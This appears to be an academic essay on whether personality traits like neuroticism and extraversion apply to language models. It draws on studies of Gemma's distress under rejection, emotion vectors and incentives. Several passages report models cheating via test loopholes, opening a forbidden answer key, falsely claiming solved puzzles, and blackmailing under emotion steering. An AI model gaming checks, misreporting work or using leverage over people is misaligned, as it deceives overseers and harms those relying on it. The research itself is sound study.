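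To have traits in Gray's sense, a machine would have to assign positive or negative value to what it encounters, and those values would have to energize or interrupt its behavior. The conflict system is the easiest to look for. Suppose a software agent has instructions to free up disk space and finds a large folder labeled "do not delete". If it stops and checks the contents before deciding, it is doing what the inhibition system does for the mouse. If agents differed consistently in how easily they stopped, they would differ in something close to the sensitivity Gray had in mind. But an agent might also stop because post-training taught it to follow labels, without weighing anything.

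### Traits as settings of a goal-seeking system

DeYoung's Cybernetic Big Five Theory relates all five dimensions to the pursuit of goals. Cybernetics studies systems that steer themselves by feedback, comparing their current state with their goal. Such a system has to keep pursuing its goals despite distractions, but also change its methods when they stop working. *Structural equation modeling of the associations between amygdala activation, personality, and internalizing* (Neumann, 2020) describes how DeYoung groups the Big Five by these two needs. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism make up stability, while extraversion and openness make up plasticity. The two needs can compete, because someone who is always exploring new options may never finish anything.

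Bednorz and Religa list what each dimension does in this scheme. The last column below adds possible counterparts in a software agent, which are not part of DeYoung's theory.

| Dimension | Job in pursuing goals | What might vary between agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuroticism | Defensive responses to uncertainty, threat and punishment | How little it takes to make the agent abandon or restrict its plan |
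| Extraversion | Exploring through action and engaging with specific rewards | How readily it tries an untested action that might pay off |
| Openness | Exploring through thought and engaging with information | How much it investigates beyond what the task requires |
| Agreeableness | Cooperating and coordinating goals with others | How far it adjusts its plan to other people's goals |
| Conscientiousness | Protecting distant or abstract goals from disruption | How well it returns to a long task after an interruption |

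DeYoung's theory requires less of a machine's physical makeup than Eysenck's or Gray's, but more of its organization. The machine needs goals, a way to detect whether it is reaching them, and several possible responses when it isn't. It also needs stable settings, so that one agent consistently gives up sooner than another across different tasks.

### Does the material matter?

If traits are settings of a control system, they arguably don't require biology. One thermostat may use a metal strip that bends as the room cools and another a digital sensor, but both have a setting for how far the temperature may fall before the heating comes on. Either one will switch on more often and keep the room steadier if that setting is half a degree rather than three. If we know the setting, we can predict how much the temperature will vary without knowing what the thermostat is made of. Similarly, if conscientiousness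 is a setting for how strongly a system protects distant goals, anything that pursues distant goals could have more or less of it. Philosophers call the general version of this view functionalism, which holds that a state is mental because of its role, whatever carries out that role.

Brain research gives the argument some support. Neumann cites earlier work connecting both neuroticism and extraversion to stronger activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in judging what matters to us. Since the two traits are so different, we need to know the function of this activity, not just whether it occurs, to tell them apart.

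A functionalist still has to explain why we wouldn't call a thermostat conscientious. The most natural explanation is that a thermostat has one goal and one response, while DeYoung's theory describes a system that chooses among goals, interprets what happens and invents new strategies. A language model acting as an agent does much more of this than a thermostat. In a passage Neumann quotes, DeYoung and Robert Krueger use the theory to describe mental disorder as a persistent failure to move toward one's goals because one can't come up with new goals, interpretations or strategies. A coding agent that keeps trying the same broken fix meets much of that description, but most of us would hesitate to say it has a disorder, perhaps because we assume that disorders involve suffering or harm to the one who has them.

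One objection to the functional argument is that researchers found these settings by studying people. Defensive responses to uncertainty, threat and punishment form a single dimension because they tend to rise and fall together in humans, probably in part because they share brain systems and chemistry. DeYoung links the three stability traits to serotonin. A language model has no serotonin, and one that handles ambiguous instructions badly may not handle criticism badly. Each job in the table might correspond to several unrelated settings in a model, or one setting might do two of the jobs. So even if functionalism is correct, it shows only that a machine could have the Big Five, not that language models do.

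The evolutionary side of the theory raises a related problem, because threats and rewards have shaped the human mechanisms for hundreds of thousands of years, whereas developers shaped the model's in months, mostly with text. For a functionalist, this history matters only if it made the two systems work differently. For example, a model might have learned to describe what frightened people do without acquiring anything that protects it from threats.

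A second objection is that a chatbot that answers one question and then starts a new conversation has no distant goal to protect. Its developers may have trained it to be helpful, but that could be a tendency to respond in certain ways rather than a goal it keeps track of. An agent working on a large software project is a better candidate. Its goal may come from a user's instructions, but employees also get goals from their managers, and we still call some of them more conscientious than others. Wherever the goal comes from, the theory requires it to keep directing the agent's choices through interruptions and setbacks.

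The objection from stakes is harder to answer. Hunger, injury and rejection are bad for a person, which is why threats and rewards influence human behavior. A chatbot that fails at a task doesn't go hungry. Developers do use rewards in post-training, but these are numbers that determine how the model's parameters change, and the model doesn't receive them in ordinary use. A functionalist can reply that people evolved to respond to food and danger without receiving evolutionary fitness itself as a reward, and that training might likewise produce a model that treats some outcomes as things to avoid. The emotion vector experiments suggest that something in a model can shift its behavior under pressure, but they don't show that anything is at stake for the model.

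How much this objection matters depends on the dimension. Conscientiousness keeps behavior directed at a distant goal, and a system could do that whether or not it had anything to lose. Agreeableness adjusts plans to other people's goals, which doesn't obviously require needs of one's own either. Threat and reward are different because we naturally ask who or what they are bad or good for. An agent with a deadline can face a threat if any obstacle to a goal counts as one. But if a threat has to endanger the system's own welfare, then neuroticism applies only to systems that have a welfare, and measuring behavior won't settle whether it applies to a given system.

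### Weights as a constitution

Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, proposes that temperament suits language models better than personality does. Jeong's first reason is that models don't develop, since their tendencies are already in place when training ends. The second is that a model's architecture and weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are its constitution, as biology is an infant's. Jeong also holds that models differ mainly in how they react to changes and withstand pressure, which matches the emphasis on reactivity and self-regulation in research on infants.

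Jeong divides an agent into a core and a shell. The core is the architecture and weights, which are fixed once the model is in use. The shell is everything that can change around them, such as the developer's instructions, the available tools and the conversation so far. If a model stays calm only because its instructions tell it to, the calm belongs to the shell, and another developer can remove it by deleting that instruction. A tendency that persists under many sets of instructions is a better candidate for a trait.

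Jeong puts both pretraining and post-training in the core because both change the model's fixed weights. But elsewhere in the paper, Jeong describes a model without post-training as lacking an "alignment Shell", as if post-training were part of the changeable outer layer. This inconsistency reflects a real difficulty in separating a model's temperament from its upbringing. In children, temperament is the set of tendencies that upbringing starts from. If post-training is more like upbringing, then a finished assistant's tendencies already mix constitution and upbringing, and calling all of them temperament loses the distinction that made the word useful.

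Jeong's claim that models don't develop has the same problem. A finished model may stay the same from one conversation to the next, but training changed it many times before then. Jeong made one comparison of a model before and after post-training, using a test called the Model Temperament Index, and three of four tendencies changed considerably.

If we instead treated only the pretrained network as the constitution, it wouldn't be clear whose temperament we were measuring. An infant reacts to a loud noise in her own way before anyone has taught her how to behave, but a pretrained network can continue a text as a nervous character or a calm one, depending on how the text begins. At most, it might have tendencies that show up in all its characters, such as a strong sensitivity to small changes in wording.

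Reactivity also works differently in a chatbot. Rothbart's measures include how long a child takes to recover from a reaction. If a user insults a chatbot and its next five replies are unusually apologetic, we could count those replies as its recovery time. But the model rereads the insult each time it answers, and deleting the insult may return the chatbot to normal at once. A baby who cries at a loud noise can't be reset this way, because her reaction continues in her body after the noise stops.

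Inherited tendencies are also fairly resistant to change. *The complex genetics and biology of human temperament* describes temperament as moderately stable over a lifetime but open to modification by conditioning. When researchers at the University of Oregon gave four- and six-year-olds five sessions of attention training, the children's brain responses became more adult-like, but measures of their temperament didn't change. Developers can alter a model much more easily. In the insecure-code experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, narrow training affected behavior far outside programming. This is hardly a fair comparison with five play sessions, but part of the difference is that developers can adjust a model's weights directly whenever they like, which parents can't do with a child's brain.

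Immanuel Kant, whom Rothbart quotes, described temperament as "what nature makes of the human being" and character as what people make of themselves. A model's post-training doesn't fit either description well, because it is chosen by developers rather than by nature or the model itself.

Weights are like a person's physical constitution in the limited sense that they exist before any conversation begins and influence all of them. Researchers could test whether pretraining plays a part something like inheritance. They could take five pretrained networks, give each the same five kinds of post-training, and measure how readily the resulting 25 models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They could then divide the variation in the results into a part that depends on the network, a part that depends on the post-training, and a remainder. If these came to .02, .06 and .02, the network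 would account for 20% of the variation and post-training for 60%, so the tendency would be mostly a product of post-training, the counterpart of upbringing. If the figures for network and post-training were reversed, developers would have a reason to speak of temperament, since models from the same network would stay similar despite different post-training.

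## Neuroticism: emotional instability in language models

Neuroticism is the hardest of the five dimensions to apply to a language model, because psychologists define it by distress. In a 1984 article, David Watson and Lee Anna Clark described what they called negative affectivity as "the disposition to experience aversive emotional states". By that definition, someone who acts irritably but never feels bad isn't high in the trait.

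Researchers can test part of this definition in a chatbot. They can look for a disposition, which is a readiness to respond in a certain way, by putting the chatbot in difficult situations. No experiment has settled whether the chatbot experiences anything in those situations. Whether a state is "aversive" can be partly tested. Aversive states are unpleasant, but animals also act to escape them, and a researcher could look for that kind of avoidance in a model without knowing whether it has feelings.

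Both the definition of neuroticism and its test items depend on feeling, and about 70% of the items' content is affect. The case that neuroticism requires a body is weaker, because theories of threat sensitivity describe functions that a machine could in principle perform. Whether models differ in a stable way has to be measured, and the best evidence comes from a family of models whose responses become unstable when users repeatedly tell them they are wrong.

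### Gemma under repeated rejection

Gemma is a family of models that Google lets anyone download and run. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) compared it with models from six other families by giving each model a task and rejecting its answers over several turns.

| Condition | Task | User's replies | Turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible puzzles | Number puzzles with no solution | Neutral, such as "No, that's not right. Try again." | 3 |
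| Simple questions | Matters of fact or opinion, such as the capital of France | Neutral | 3 |
| Tones | Number puzzles with no solution | Aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic | 3 |
| Extended | Number puzzles with no solution | Neutral | 8 |
| Ordinary requests | Real users' prompts | Neutral | 5 |

Soligo and colleagues collected 4,000 responses from each model and had a Claude model score the frustration in each one from 0 to 10. A mild apology scores 1 or 2, "I give up" with an admission of deep frustration scores 3 or 4, and a reply that breaks down into capital letters and rows of sad faces scores 9 or 10. They treated scores of 5 and above as high. A second language model rescored 260 responses, and the two sets of scores correlated at .79.

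More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B reached a high frustration score, compared with below 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average frustration rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. No model reached 5 before the third turn on ordinary requests, so a single-turn test would have missed nearly all of this frustration.

The models also differed in style. Gemma often talked about itself, using words like "struggling", "myself" and "breath". Gemini 2.5 Flash called its own performance "unacceptable" and "inexcusable" but stayed coherent. In one conversation it said it would no longer respond to "Wrong" or "Incorrect". Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally wrote "ugh", while GPT-5.2 and OLMo 3.1 remained almost entirely technical.

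The other models in the comparison were Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3. The evidence on newer generations is scattered. Soligo and colleagues mention a Google report in which Gemini 3 Pro used a table-flipping emoticon when frustrated, and an Anthropic report of signs of distress in Claude Opus 4.6 when its reasoning was conflicted. Neither observation is a score on the same test. Two studies from October and November 2026 examined Gemma 3 again, so the most detailed evidence still concerns a model from 2025.

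These results meet part of the requirement for a trait. Gemma's distress appeared across different tasks and tones, so it was more than a reaction to one odd prompt. But a personality dimension should also separate ordinary individuals, and only two related families stood out while the other models scored near zero. If nine out of ten people scored zero on a test of human neuroticism, the test would identify the tenth but tell us little about how the other nine differ. To tell whether Claude is more easily rattled than GPT, researchers would need a harder test or a finer scale.

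The researchers also ran a more open-ended test, in which another model tried to provoke negative emotions with dismissals and threats. Among the open models tested this way, Gemma scored highest for fear, depression and frustration, but not for anger. This pattern looks more like the withdrawal aspect of neuroticism than the volatility aspect, although frustration could belong to either.

### Where Gemma's distress comes from

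To test whether the tendency came from pretraining or post-training, Soligo and colleagues compared three finished models with the pretrained networks behind them. A pretrained network doesn't reliably act as an assistant, so they gave it the beginning of an assistant's reply and let it continue. They took 20 of Gemma's frustrated replies, cut each one off either near the start (for number puzzles only) or where emotional language first appeared, and had Claude paraphrase the fragments so they no longer sounded like Gemma. Every network then wrote 50 continuations of each fragment.

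The pretrained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo behaved much alike, and none averaged above 1.5 for frustration on the puzzles. On the text questions, 14% of pretrained OLMo's continuations scored 5 or more, compared with 8% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen. Post-training increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. When the fragment ended before any emotion had appeared, post-trained Gemma's continuations reached high frustration 6% of the time, compared with 2% for pretrained Gemma and 0% for post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

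The gap between 2% and 6% is small compared with the 70% in long conversations because these tests involved no further rejection. The comparison also used Qwen 2.5 because Qwen 3's pretrained network isn't public. Still, if the networks start out similar and the finished models differ, Gemma's distress is more like a result of upbringing than of temperament. The researchers can't say what in Google's post-training caused it because they had no access to the details.

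When the prompts told Gemma that it was naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible was also a win, its average frustration in three-turn conversations fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or higher. The team then selected the calmest of these responses for training. Training Gemma to imitate 650 calm responses didn't work, but direct preference optimization did. This method compares two replies to the same prompt and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Using only 280 pairs of frustrated and calm responses, it reduced the average share of high-frustration responses across the tests from 35% to 0.3%.

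All 280 training pairs concerned number puzzles, but the model also became calmer about facts, opinions and ordinary requests. This suggests that the training changed one general tendency rather than teaching 280 separate lessons. The model's scores in mathematics, science and reasoning didn't fall. If we identify a model with its weights, the calm version is a different individual with a different trait, but if we consider both versions to be Gemma, then Gemma's neuroticism was never very deeply ingrained.

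When the researchers started the retrained model in the middle of a severe breakdown, however, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more, about the same as pretrained Gemma. None of the models they tested this way consistently recovered. The retrained model seldom expressed distress but was no better at recovering from it, so in Rothbart's terms, the training reduced reactivity without improving self-regulation.

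In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found traces of Gemma's tendency toward distress without provoking it. They trained models on 450 examples of distressed replies but let training change only a random fraction of the adjustable parameters, reasoning that a model needs less change to learn a behavior it already tends toward. Gemma became about as distressed with 15–25% of the parameters as with all of them, while Qwen 3 and OLMo 3.1 fell well short at those levels. In a separate comparison, Gemma learned distress with 5% of the parameters but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in modern Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence.

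This is close to what psychologists mean by a disposition. We call a glass on a shelf fragile because it would break if it fell. Kane and colleagues measured something similar in a model that was behaving normally. Their method doesn't show whether the distress would be more than words, since the training examples consisted of words.

### Desperation and calm inside Claude

Gemma's replies are evidence of what it expresses, while Sofroniew and colleagues used their 171 emotion vectors to study what happens inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first checked that the vectors respond to situations as well as emotional language. In one test, a user tells Claude that they have taken a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice, and the researchers vary only the amount. As the dose becomes life-threatening, activity along the "afraid" vector rises and activity along the "calm" vector falls.

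The researchers then tested the model's preferences by having it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being "trusted with something important to someone" to helping defraud elderly people of their savings. The more an activity activated vectors for pleasant emotions, the more the model tended to prefer it. When the researchers strengthened such a vector while the model was reading an option, the model preferred that option more, so the vectors influence its choices.

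This is relevant to the word "aversive" in Watson and Clark's definition. Claude tends to choose what it represents as pleasant, and an aversive state would have to influence choices in this way, among other things. But avoiding an activity is different from trying to escape a state. To test whether a model tries to escape, a researcher could put it in a conversation that strongly activates "desperate", give it a neutral way to change the subject, and check whether it does so more often than a model in an equally difficult conversation that activates "desperate" less.

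The cheating experiments come closer to emotional instability. Claude had to write programs that met impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers within an unrealistically short time. A loophole in the tests let a program pass without solving the general problem. Activity along the "desperate" vector was low on the first attempt, rose after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. It fell once the cheating solution passed. Strengthening the vector increased cheating, and strengthening "calm" reduced it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering toward desperation raised cheating from 5% to 70%.

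The model's tone while cheating also depended on the vector. Suppressing "calm" led to outbursts in capital letters and celebration when the tests passed. Strengthening "desperate" raised cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical while it cheated.

Negative emotions affected Claude's behavior in different ways. In the blackmail scenario, strengthening "desperate" made blackmail more common, but so did weakening "nervous", as if the model had become less hesitant. A moderate increase in "angry" also raised the blackmail rate, while a large one led the model to reveal the secret to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Jhaveri and colleagues describe a similar contrast in another team's work. Strengthening a pain vector made several models choose harmful options in 25–75% of trials, up from 0–4%, but an equally strong fear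 vector had no such effect.

Fear and anger also affect people's behavior differently, but neuroticism is one dimension because people who are often frightened also tend to be often angry. Steering experiments can't test whether models show the same pattern, because the researchers choose the level of each emotion. A test would need to measure how strongly each emotion vector responds to the same setbacks in many models, then check whether models with a strong "afraid" response usually have a strong "angry" response as well.

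### Steering neuroticism itself

In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for neuroticism directly in a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. They wrote 500 pairs of reactions to everyday situations, one neurotic and one emotionally stable. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature was active for 322 of the neurotic reactions and 48 of the stable ones.

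To test whether the feature responded to meaning or to particular words, they paraphrased all the reactions. After paraphrasing, the feature was active for 252 neurotic reactions and 101 stable ones, so the difference had shrunk by 45%, from 274 to 151. The difference did not shrink for the features they selected for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and it shrank by only 7% for the extraversion feature. The neuroticism feature therefore captured some meaning but depended more on wording than the others did, perhaps because neurotic reactions contain so many emotion words.

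Zhang and colleagues next steered the model while it gave advice about realistic situations and chose among several options. Without steering, it picked the more neurotic option 21% of the time. Strengthening the feature raised this rate to 44%, and reversing the feature lowered it to 10%. About 95% of the answers remained coherent in both cases. Prompting the model to have a neurotic personality had almost no effect, as it still made neurotic choices only 22% of the time.

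On a separate test of social skills, strengthening the feature made the model worse at managing goals and following rules, but somewhat better at creative tasks and social warmth. Zhang and colleagues note that this resembles the costs and benefits of neuroticism in people. This result is more interesting than the change in advice because nobody had selected the feature for its effect on rule following, though it comes from one small model. The researchers also held the feature at a fixed level throughout each test, so the steering itself produced the consistency that a trait is meant to explain. The experiment therefore doesn't show how neurotic the model is without steering.

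### Lasting moods or a lasting readiness to react

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the emotion vectors as mostly "local", meaning that they follow the current text instead of storing a lasting mood. When Claude tells a story about a grieving widow, the vectors represent the widow's emotions, and they may return to representing Claude's when the story ends. The lack of a stored mood would rule out neuroticism if the trait consists of lasting moods, but not if it consists of a lasting readiness to react.

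Definitions of neuroticism usually include both reactivity and persistence. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) summarizes it as a tendency toward "strong and persistent negative emotions" and adds that people high in it are reactive and easily upset. Researchers also study persistence separately. *SCoPE* (2026) reviews work on emotional inertia, the tendency of a person's feelings to carry over from one moment to the next, so that earlier feelings predict later ones until they decay toward a baseline. Goldenberg and Gross place emotions between reflexes and moods because they expect an emotion to last long enough to shape a whole episode of behavior.

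After an unpleasant phone call, one person shouts at the wall and forgets about it five minutes later, while another hardly reacts but broods for the rest of the week. Most of us would call the second person at least as neurotic as the first, so a theory of neuroticism that covers only reactions would leave out cases like this. Items such as "Often feel blue" also concern how someone feels much of the time, regardless of what has just happened. If neuroticism requires such moods, a model with only local emotions can have at most the half that consists of reactions.

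The case for treating neuroticism as a readiness is that a trait is a lasting tendency, while the states that express it come and go. A neurotic person is still neurotic while asleep or during a good week. Trait scores also describe averages, and an average can be high without any single state lasting long. Post-training made Sonnet 4.5's "gloomy" and "broody" vectors more active and its "exasperated" vector less active. If a model produces a slightly gloomy state in each conversation, its average is gloomy even though it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next.

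The first neutral turn after a series of rejections can show whether a model's distress carries over between turns or depends only on the current message. Suppose each rejection adds one point of distress, and three quarters of the previous turn's distress carries over. Distress then rises from 1 to 1.75 to 2.31, reaching 3.47 after seven rejections. If the next message is neutral, it adds nothing, but 2.6 points carry over. With no carryover, distress would drop to zero.

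Jhaveri and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B by rejecting its answers to puzzles and ordinary requests, then sending a neutral message. They compared each conversation with a matched one that lacked the provocation. On ordinary requests, four rejections raised the model's judged frustration from 0.33 to 4.58. The frustration built up turn by turn, as inertia would predict, but a single neutral message brought it down to nearly zero. The build-up requires some record of the earlier rejections, and the quick recovery suggests that this record is simply the text of the conversation, which the model can reread at every turn. The model therefore seems to respond to the repeated rejections in that text rather than to a feeling left over from earlier turns.

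One measure did stay raised after the neutral turn: the model's scores on a questionnaire about negative moods, which the researchers gave it in a side conversation containing everything said so far. The raised scores could reflect a kind of mood that doesn't appear in ordinary replies. Alternatively, the model may have read a transcript in which an assistant failed repeatedly and answered as such an assistant would. To distinguish these, someone could show the model another assistant's failures and have it fill in the questionnaire on that assistant's behalf. If the scores matched, reading comprehension would be enough to explain the raised self-report.

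For current models, readiness to react seems the better basis for neuroticism. It predicts what Gemma will do under pressure, and it fits how these systems work. But it leaves out the lasting moods that are part of the human trait, so it would be misleading to call a model depressed or say it had a bad week. This could change for agents that run for days and keep notes for themselves. An agent that wrote "I keep failing at this" in its notes would read the sentence again the next day, which would work a little like a mood persisting.

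### What models report on questionnaires

Studies that give models human questionnaires often describe the models as low in neuroticism. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports "consistently low Neuroticism" for four models and two agent systems, but its figures are less clear. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and one agent system scored about 28 to 33 out of 60, with Claude the lowest at 28. If each of the scale's twelve items is scored from 1 to 5, a total of 28 is an average answer of 2.3, between "disagree" and "neutral". Elsewhere, the paper uses about 30 as its example of a medium level.

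A different questionnaire gave the opposite result. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) used Eysenck's personality inventory, among others, and found high neuroticism in almost all the models, with Gemma 3 among the highest. Neuroticism scores on that inventory also changed a good deal between runs, while a modern Big Five questionnaire gave very stable scores.

Gemma's high neuroticism score matches its behavior under rejection, but the other models' scores don't match theirs. If almost all models score high and only Gemma and Gemini become severely distressed, the questionnaire isn't measuring how prone a model is to severe distress. Low scores are no better as evidence, since they may only reflect socially desirable answers. Questionnaires that present each item to a fresh copy of the model also record only first replies, and Gemma seldom shows strong distress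 that early.

Yu and colleagues varied the situation by telling models that they were in a bar or had just lost a job. Divorce and unemployment changed the personality scores most. But a chatbot can't lose a job as a person can, so it has to imagine how someone who had lost one would answer. Rejecting its work is a more natural test because the rejection really happens to it. A researcher could combine the methods by giving several models the neuroticism items before and after seven rejections. If the size of the change in a model's score predicted how it behaved under pressure, self-report would be useful for this trait.

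### Learned style or internal state

A simpler explanation of Gemma's outbursts is that it may have learned them from the writing of people on the internet, who apologize, despair and type in capitals when they can't solve a problem. Gemma's use of the word "breath" supports this, since it doesn't breathe, and so does the fact that training on only 280 pairs removed the behavior. On this view, Gemma has a dramatic way of writing about failure, and calling it neurotic would be like calling an actor neurotic because of his roles. Soligo and colleagues say their behavioral evidence can't show whether the outbursts come from internal states, roleplay or learned patterns of text.

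Evidence from inside the models goes further, but some of it fits either view. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* looks for the components of a network that produce emotional expression, using input texts that contain no emotion words, so the network can't just be reacting to those words. But the researchers guided the model to express each emotion, and an actor told to look sad also has internal processes that produce the sad face.

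Soligo and colleagues tested whether their training had changed only Gemma's wording. A network processes text in a sequence of layers, and the later layers are closer to the choice of words. Training only layer 40 and above did little to reduce the distress, but training only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training all the layers. The researchers also estimated the emotion represented in the middle layers and found less of it in the retrained model, even when it read highly frustrated text. These results make it unlikely that only the wording changed, though a habit of style could also begin well before the final layers.

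The best test is whether the state affects more than the model's tone. Jhaveri and colleagues gave Gemma either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, then a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. Misbehavior rose from 49% after neutral replies to 65% after rejections. Nearly all of the increase came from reading the answer key, which a change in writing style alone wouldn't explain.

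They also measured frustration and desperation in Gemma's internal activity just before each opportunity to misbehave. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of misbehavior, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. The frustration that a judge saw in the text didn't predict misbehavior. Together with Claude's composed cheating, this means that a model's emotional language doesn't reliably show whether something like emotion is influencing its behavior.

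There are reasons to be cautious about the internal measures. When Jhaveri and colleagues directly strengthened desperation in Gemma, its misbehavior fell by 4 percentage points, about as much as when they pushed its activity in a random direction. They used small changes, so this is only weak evidence that desperation wasn't the cause. The rejections also had no effect on how well the model corrected arithmetic errors. All their measures of distress rose under rejection, but different measures were highest in different situations. They therefore describe "a family of related states", which is a problem because neuroticism is supposed to be a single dimension.

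Goldenberg and Gross would raise a more basic objection. In people, the same emotion produces different brain activity in different individuals and situations, so they regard a fixed pattern for fear as closer to a concept of fear than to the emotion itself. *Too Categorical to be Human* provides some support for this view. In the study, 72 people and eight language models imagined 270 emotional situations and rated each on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. The models drew sharper boundaries between emotions than people did, and models from different companies agreed with each other more than groups of people did. In one model family whose training stages are public, this pattern was present before post-training, which didn't change it.

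If models share nearly the same emotion concepts, those concepts can't explain why Gemma breaks down and OLMo doesn't. The difference must be in how readily the concepts become active when the assistant itself is failing. That explanation fits the Gemma study, where the pretrained networks were similar, and Sofroniew and colleagues' finding that Claude's emotion vectors come from pretraining while post-training changes how active they are. It also makes the comparison to an actor less convincing. An actor has a personality apart from the role, but nobody has identified a calmer Gemma apart from the one users meet. If the assistant is a character, its readiness to despair may be as real as any of its other traits.

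A measure of emotional instability should use the difference between a model's behavior after rejection and after neutral replies, because a model that breaks fewer rules overall may simply be more obedient. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the original Gemma and several retrained versions the same conversations, each containing seven rejections, so that differences in their earlier replies couldn't explain what they did next. All the retrained versions misbehaved less and had lower internal frustration and desperation. But they also misbehaved less after neutral conversations, and only two of the five training methods clearly reduced the additional misbehavior that rejection caused. Both also made the model worse at correcting errors.

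## Extraversion: reward, energy and sociability

Psychologists have never agreed on what extraversion is about, though they agree that neuroticism is about negative emotion. Some think the core of extraversion is feeling good, while others think it is wanting rewards, seeking attention or taking charge. A chatbot could take charge of a conversation whether or not it enjoyed anything, so whether extraversion can apply to language models depends heavily on which account is right.

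In *Extraversion*, Wilt and Revelle define the trait broadly. Extraverts tend to experience and show positive affect, behave assertively, think decisively and want social attention. In everyday terms, they are energetic, dominant, spontaneous and sociable. This definition describes extraverts well but doesn't explain why these characteristics tend to occur together.

### What holds extraversion together

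Watson and Clark thought positive emotion links the ambitious, dominant side of extraversion to its warm, sociable side. *Clarifying the Relation Between Extraversion and Positive Affect* (Smillie, DeYoung and Hall, 2014) discusses their 1997 finding that each side correlated more strongly with positive affect than with the other side, as we would expect if they were right. The connection between extraversion and positive affect also proved robust in four studies and a meta-analysis by Lucas and Fujita (2000), where the choice of questionnaire made little difference.

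In the same year, Lucas and another group of colleagues argued that the core of extraversion is sensitivity to rewards. They compared questionnaire answers from students in 39 countries and concluded that the narrower traits within extraversion go together because they all involve responding to rewards, not because they all involve sociability. In 2002, Ashton, Lee and Paunonen tested this idea against their own, that extraverts behave in ways that attract social attention. In their sample of 200 people, social attention accounted better for what the narrower traits had in common.

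The case for assertiveness or dominance comes mostly from how psychologists have built their tests. Many of the inventories that Wilt and Revelle review include a similar trait, under names such as ascendance, social potency and ambition. They also describe a more radical view, the network perspective, which holds that extraversion has no core. In this view, feelings, actions and thoughts influence one another over time, and "extraversion" is a summary of the result.

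Merchán-Clavellino and colleagues found only a weak correlation (.18) between reward sensitivity and positive affect in 467 Spanish students. Differences in reward sensitivity accounted for about 3% of the variation in positive affect. Reward sensitivity correlated almost as strongly with negative affect (.17), so students who were more sensitive to reward tended to report slightly more of both positive and negative emotion.

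| Proposed core | What a chatbot would need |
| --- | --- |
| Positive emotion | Pleasant, energetic states, or functional emotions that resemble them |
| Reward sensitivity | A tendency to choose differently or try harder when something good is on offer |
| Social attention | A tendency to act in ways that draw attention to itself |
| Assertiveness | A tendency to take the lead, state opinions and propose plans |
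| None (network view) | Some of the parts, each of which researchers would have to check separately |

In people, acting extraverted can lead to feeling energetic. Smillie and colleagues describe experiments in which people told to act bold and talkative during a conversation afterwards reported more positive affect than people told to act reserved. The difference was largest for excited, energetic feelings, at .85 standard deviations. A chatbot told to be bold and talkative will usually comply, but there is no evidence that it then feels energetic, so we can infer less from bold behavior about a chatbot's states than about a person's.

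### Three meanings of "reward"

Engineers use "reward" to mean the score that guides changes to a model's weights in post-training. Giving high scores to short answers would make a model terse, but it wouldn't make the model eager for rewards.

Wanting a reward is different from enjoying it. Someone can badly want a cigarette, for example, and hardly enjoy it. Bednorz and Religa connect extraversion with both, linking "wanting" to dopamine and "liking" to the body's own opioids.

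A model can also respond to a reward that its prompt describes, such as a promised payment. Reward sensitivity is how strongly an individual responds to signs that something good is available, so this is the only kind of response that could count as reward sensitivity in a deployed model. Pleasure doesn't count because it is a reaction to getting something good, and a deployed model doesn't normally receive training scores to respond to.

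Even a promised payment is hard to interpret, because it offers the model a reward and also suggests that the user cares about the quality of the work. A good experiment has to separate these two effects.

### Offering models an incentive

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, told five older models, including GPT-4o, that completing a task would earn them $1,000. When a model had to choose between two tasks and then do one, it chose the task with the promised money more often. The models also chose a task more often when it came with a threat of punishment. Models seeking good outcomes would normally avoid a task that carries a penalty. These models may have been responding to any sign that a task was important, unless they took the threat to apply to skipping the task.

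The promise improved the work of some models but not others. Calling a task meaningless or futile had a more consistent effect, reducing the models' effort, performance and response length. But the futility prompt included the words "no point in trying hard", which are close to an instruction not to try.

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 newer models on eight tasks that economists use to measure effort in people, with each model attempting each task 20 times. Promising money for correct answers had no detectable effect. On some tasks the models could not have improved. They solved every addition problem, for example, without being promised anything. But they solved only 25% of the Sudoku puzzles and counted the zeros in a grid correctly only 27% of the time, so they could have improved on those tasks if more effort would have helped.

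Money may be the wrong incentive for models because they can't spend it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) therefore based incentives on models' own preferences. They had seven models choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. They used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and the rankings predicted the models' choices between other pairs 94% of the time. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for imaginary competitions. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won.

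A panel of other language models compared 8,400 pairs of texts without access to the outcomes promised in the prompts. If preferences worked as incentives, the texts written for a highly ranked outcome should have won clearly more often than those written for a low-ranked one. They won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

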